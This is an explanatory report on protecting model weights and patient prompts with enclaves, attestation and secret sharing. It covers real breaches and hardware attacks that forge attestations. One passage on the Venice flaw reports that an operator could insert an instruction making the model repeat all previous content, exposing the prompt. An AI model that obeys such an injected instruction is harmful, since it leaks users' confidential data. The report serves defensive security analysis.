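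The approved measurement may also cover less than the vendor expects. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which one attestation covers a whole machine, and the individual programs start later. Two programs on the machine therefore have the same attestation, and either could fetch the other's keys, so the company had to add a separate proof of identity for each program. Its broker also does not release the key if someone starts the approved program with different settings.

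Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design in which the enclave and the key broker must attest to each other before the enclave receives the key. Verifying the broker matters to the hospital too, because a false broker could give the enclave the key to a different model.

In September 2026, OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. The vendor signs the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights, and can withdraw permission later. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that OPAQUE ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers. But all 91 tests in the public test suite use invented certificates, and none checks a GPU's signature, so a vendor that passes them still has to test its actual machines.

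### Hiding the prompt or hiding the weights

Providers use the word "confidential" to promise either that the provider can't read the customer's prompt or that the company hosting the model can't read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these promises as independent, and a service can easily keep only one of them. For example, if the host decrypts each prompt before passing it to the enclave, the weights stay secret but the host can read every prompt.

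Most commercial services focus on protecting the prompt. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple runs its own models on servers with its own chips and publishes the software images. The phone sends data only to servers whose measurements appear in a public log. Since Apple owns both the models and the servers, it has no outside host to hide the weights from. *OpenPcc* (2026) argues that other companies can't adopt Apple's system or Google's similar Private AI Compute, because both depend on proprietary hardware and a closed ecosystem. Meta uses enclaves for AI features in WhatsApp and, according to its *private processing technical whitepaper*, relies on attestation to let outsiders verify what its servers run.

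OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. Prompts and answers stay encrypted outside attested hardware, and in theory even OpenAI's engineers can't read them, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The product is in alpha and has no general release date. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an automated companion system that looks for patterns of misuse across a customer's requests. It reports only the type of risk to OpenAI, while the customer gets the full alert.

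Anthropic has also announced a product that gives customers more control over their stored data. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* that customers keep their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. This protects the records after the model has answered, but it doesn't by itself hide a prompt from the machine processing it. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs addresses that problem and also covers the weights, but it describes a design that hospitals can't yet buy as a service.

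Cohere's Model Vault comes closer to what the hospital needs. Each customer gets a separate deployment of a Cohere model, and since September 2026 that deployment can run in an enclave on Intel or AMD processors with protected NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere promises that neither it nor the cloud provider can read customer data. The same isolation should keep the cloud provider from reading the weights if they also arrive encrypted. Kerner reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026) that the company charges nothing extra for the enclave option and plans to publish the full software so that auditors can look for leaks.

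Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts. This matters to the hospital because an attestation from the morning is little evidence of what the machine is running if it has since restarted with different software.

### How much speed an enclave costs

In NVIDIA's own benchmarks, inference on Blackwell GPUs in protected mode ran at up to 98% of the ordinary speed. That is a best-case figure from the company that sells the chips, but Rajore and colleagues' test of Llama2-7B, described earlier, also showed a slowdown of only about 2%. Protected mode can cover eight GPUs, with encrypted links between them.

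The slowdown is small because the GPU computes on unencrypted numbers in its own private memory. Most of the extra work is encrypting the data that goes in and out. For a language model, that data is a little text per request and the weights once at the start.

At the speeds in that test, an enclave could answer "yes" or "no" for each of the hospital's 200 notes in a total of 11 seconds, while MPC would need 41 minutes. A 100-token explanation would take the enclave about eight seconds, even if it reprocessed the whole text for every new token, compared with at least 4.6 hours for PUMA.

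### Failures in the software around the enclave

So far, attackers have had more success exploiting careless mistakes in software than flaws in chips. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes three cases, each with a different cause.

The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and waited to see whether anyone used them. OpenRouter, which resells access to models, afterwards disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only enclave-based inference. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave, and the attack also went through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave. Phala had been receiving 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter, most of its traffic, and has received none from it since 11 November 2026.

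At NEAR AI, the enclave was switched on and attested to exactly the program that the company had installed, but that program was vulnerable. It included SGLang, a popular open-source tool for serving models, whose function for updating the weights can be made to execute any code sent to it. The function is supposed to require an administrator password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker found a bug in the company's proxy, the program that receives outside requests, and used it to run malicious code inside the enclave.

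Anyone could have read this configuration beforehand, and teemoon, a company that reviews NEAR AI's software, did. It pointed out in August that the control functions needed no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It missed the bug in the proxy and did not notice that one of the functions could run code.

The flaw at Venice, a reseller, is on the route to the enclave. The customer's software encrypts the prompt but sends the key for encrypting the answer alongside it in a plaintext header. Venice's server rewrites this header on every request, so an insider could replace the customer's key with their own and read the answers. KTibow, the researcher who reported the flaw, added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat all previous content, which would reveal the prompt as well. In four reviews since March, one of them by Miller, volunteers had looked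 at the same code without noticing the flaw.

An attestation can be valid when the software it covers contains a back door. In May 2026, *Is private inference real yet?*, an earlier review by Miller, found that all of Phala's own models were running development software that let the operator log in remotely. The login was part of the measured software, so the attestation was accurate and its signature valid, and no check by the customer's software could have removed the login.

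Miller attributes much of this to a lack of organised auditing. He knows of only one professional audit of these systems, a 2025 audit of dstack, a software layer that NEAR AI and Phala both use, and no provider pays outsiders to find flaws in them. The hospital can avoid the three failures he describes by rejecting development versions, putting the key used to encrypt the answer inside the encrypted request, and paying a specialist to test the proxy and the serving software. Customers of a large provider would need the same evidence, even if its engineers were better than Phala's.

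### Attacks on the hardware

The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, but the encrypted data travel along exposed wires to the memory modules. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and the memory modules. The board for one attack, Battering RAM, cost about $50. The other two, WireTap and TEE.fail, each needed less than $1,000 of equipment.

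WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail all exploit the way server processors save time by encrypting the same value at the same address identically every time. WireTap and TEE.fail recorded the encrypted traffic while a processor was signing and used repeated values to recover its secret attestation key. Battering RAM redirected memory addresses while the machine was running, so that the processor accepted encrypted data from the wrong place or an earlier time. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on the older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which current Intel and AMD servers use.

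Stealing an attestation key does more damage than reading one machine's memory. The thief can sign an attestation for a computer with no protection and use it to get the weight key from the vendor's broker. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is still inside the hardware or an attacker has extracted it. TEE.fail also affected protected GPUs, because its forged processor attestations made unprotected GPU jobs look protected.

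Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is a fair description, but the model vendor's weights may be worth millions, and an attacker needs a thousand dollars, some skill, and time alone with a server. RAND's recommendations on protecting model weights, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite, therefore require enclaves with physical protection for the most dangerous models.

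The attacks make the machine's location important. A hospital employee can take apart a machine kept at the hospital to get the weights, and the vendor can do the same at its own office to get the notes. A guarded data centre that belongs to neither is safer. The vendor should also have its broker accept attestations only from the chips installed there, so that a key stolen from another server is useless.

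### Whether an enclave is private enough

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is sceptical of enclaves. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, compare them with the end-to-end encryption of messaging services such as Signal, where mathematics guarantees that the company can't read a message. They worry less about AI features that run on the phone, but doubt that an enclave solves the problem once the computation moves to a company's server. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* makes a similar distinction, and lists the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and abuse-monitoring systems among the parties users still have to trust.

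The same essay describes benefits of enclaves for both users and the security of weights. It cites the lawsuit in which the *New York Times* obtained an order requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. A provider can hand over only what it can read, so an enclave that keeps no records would leave much less for a court, a thief or a curious employee to obtain.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they compare enclaves with different alternatives. Someone who sends a message through Signal already has a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and moving the message's contents into an enclave weakens it. A hospital that would otherwise send its notes to an ordinary online model has no technical guarantee. An enclave is a clear improvement for the hospital, even though MPC would require it to trust less hardware.

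### Splitting the work between an enclave and an ordinary GPU

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a mixed design that keeps the weights out of the enclave. The customer controls an enclave in the provider's cloud, and the provider keeps its weights on ordinary GPUs. The enclave handles softmax, normalisation and word selection, none of which needs the large weight matrices. For each matrix product, it sends masked numbers to the GPU.

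Suppose a token's numbers are 2 and 7 and the secret weights are 3 and 5, so the result should be 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41. During set-up, the enclave sends the GPU two public numbers, 1 and 4. The GPU multiplies them by the weights and returns 1 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 23. The enclave then picks a secret multiplier, say 10, and adds 10 × 1 and 10 × 4 to the token's numbers. The GPU receives 12 and 47 and returns 12 × 3 + 47 × 5 = 271. The enclave subtracts 10 × 23 = 230 to get 41, without having received the weights.

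Huang and colleagues tested Talaria with models of up to 70 billion weights. On a collection of patient notes, an existing attack recovered 98.6% of the prompt's tokens from unprotected intermediate values and 1.5% from masked ones. Across four collections, masking reduced the average recovered from about 97.5% to 1.34%. Talaria's answers were identical to the original model's. With up to 32 customers at once, it was faster than giving each customer an enclave with its own copy of the model.

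However, the way the enclave builds the mask creates a weakness. The provider knows the public numbers 1 and 4, so it knows that the second part of the mask is always four times the first. It can compute 4 × 12 − 47 = 1, which cancels the mask and gives the same result as the unmasked numbers, 4 × 2 − 7 = 1. With 4,096 numbers per token and 1,000 rows of public numbers, the provider could compute 3,096 such combinations exactly. Because it owns the model, it could also compute them for every word in the vocabulary and look for a match, much as Thomas and colleagues did with shuffled values.

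Using as many public rows as the token has numbers would close this gap, but the enclave could then solve for the weights. Huang and colleagues' privacy proof assumes a mask that covers every direction, and fewer rows can't provide one. The low recovery rates suggest that the attacks they tried didn't cancel the mask.

The secrecy of the weights also depends on the enclave more than the design implies. The enclave holds the true input and output of every matrix product, so anyone who broke into it could collect these pairs and solve for the weights, as in the attacks on shuffled values. In a model with LLaMA-7B's dimensions, the widest matrices have 11,008 inputs, so about 110 notes of 100 tokens might be enough. The hospital sends that many in little more than half a day. Huang and colleagues rely on attestation to stop a customer from changing the enclave's program to collect the pairs.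 They exclude physical attacks and assume that the provider follows the protocol.

### Running MPC inside enclaves

The vendor and the hospital can also combine the two methods by running each MPC server in its own enclave. An attacker who breaks one enclave gets only random-looking shares and has to break the other to read anything. If two outside hosts run the servers, the enclaves also make collusion harder, because the operators can't simply copy the shares from their machines' memory. The enclaves should come from different manufacturers and be kept in different buildings, because a single flaw or burglary could otherwise expose both.

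This adds a few per cent to the running time, but the service remains as slow as MPC. In the hospital's arrangement, enclaves for servers A and B would also add little secrecy, because the vendor and the hospital do not want to pool their shares. They would do better to put the dealer, the weak point of that arrangement, in an enclave, an option that Mann and colleagues mention. If an attested program created the random numbers, delivered them and deleted them, a dishonest employee at the university computing centre would have to attack the hardware to get numbers to sell.

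### What the hospital should do

The table compares secret sharing with an enclave at an outside data centre, for the 7-billion-weight model.

| | Secret shares | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| 200 one-word answers | 41 to 77 minutes, plus delivery of keys in some systems | 11 seconds |
| One 100-token explanation | At least 4.6 hours | About 8 seconds |
| Whom the two sides trust | A dealer or third server not to collude with either side | The chip makers, the authors of the program, and everyone who can touch the machine |
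| What an attacker gets from one broken machine | Shares that reveal nothing alone | The weights, and every note that passes through |
| How anyone would notice | Tags catch false values, but pooled shares leave no trace | Logs may show a misused key, but a forged attestation looks genuine |

If the hospital wants written explanations, only the enclave is fast enough. The vendor and the hospital should rent a protected machine from a data centre that neither controls. They should each build the program separately and compare the results, and the vendor should run the key broker on its own premises. They should also agree in advance who pays for an independent test of the surrounding software, because recent attackers got in through it.

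They should also prepare to detect a breach. The broker can record every release of the weight key, and go offline between planned restarts, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for models that need strict control. A request for the key at an unexpected time would stand out. Public logs of attestations and code changes would let an auditor determine later which program was running on a given day.

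The hospital can use HD Moore's method to check whether its notes have leaked. It can invent a patient with an email address that appears nowhere else and include the record among the day's notes. If a message ever arrives at that address, somebody has read the notes. The absence of a message wouldn't prove that the notes are secret, but the test adds only one note a day and can expose a leak even when every attestation is valid.
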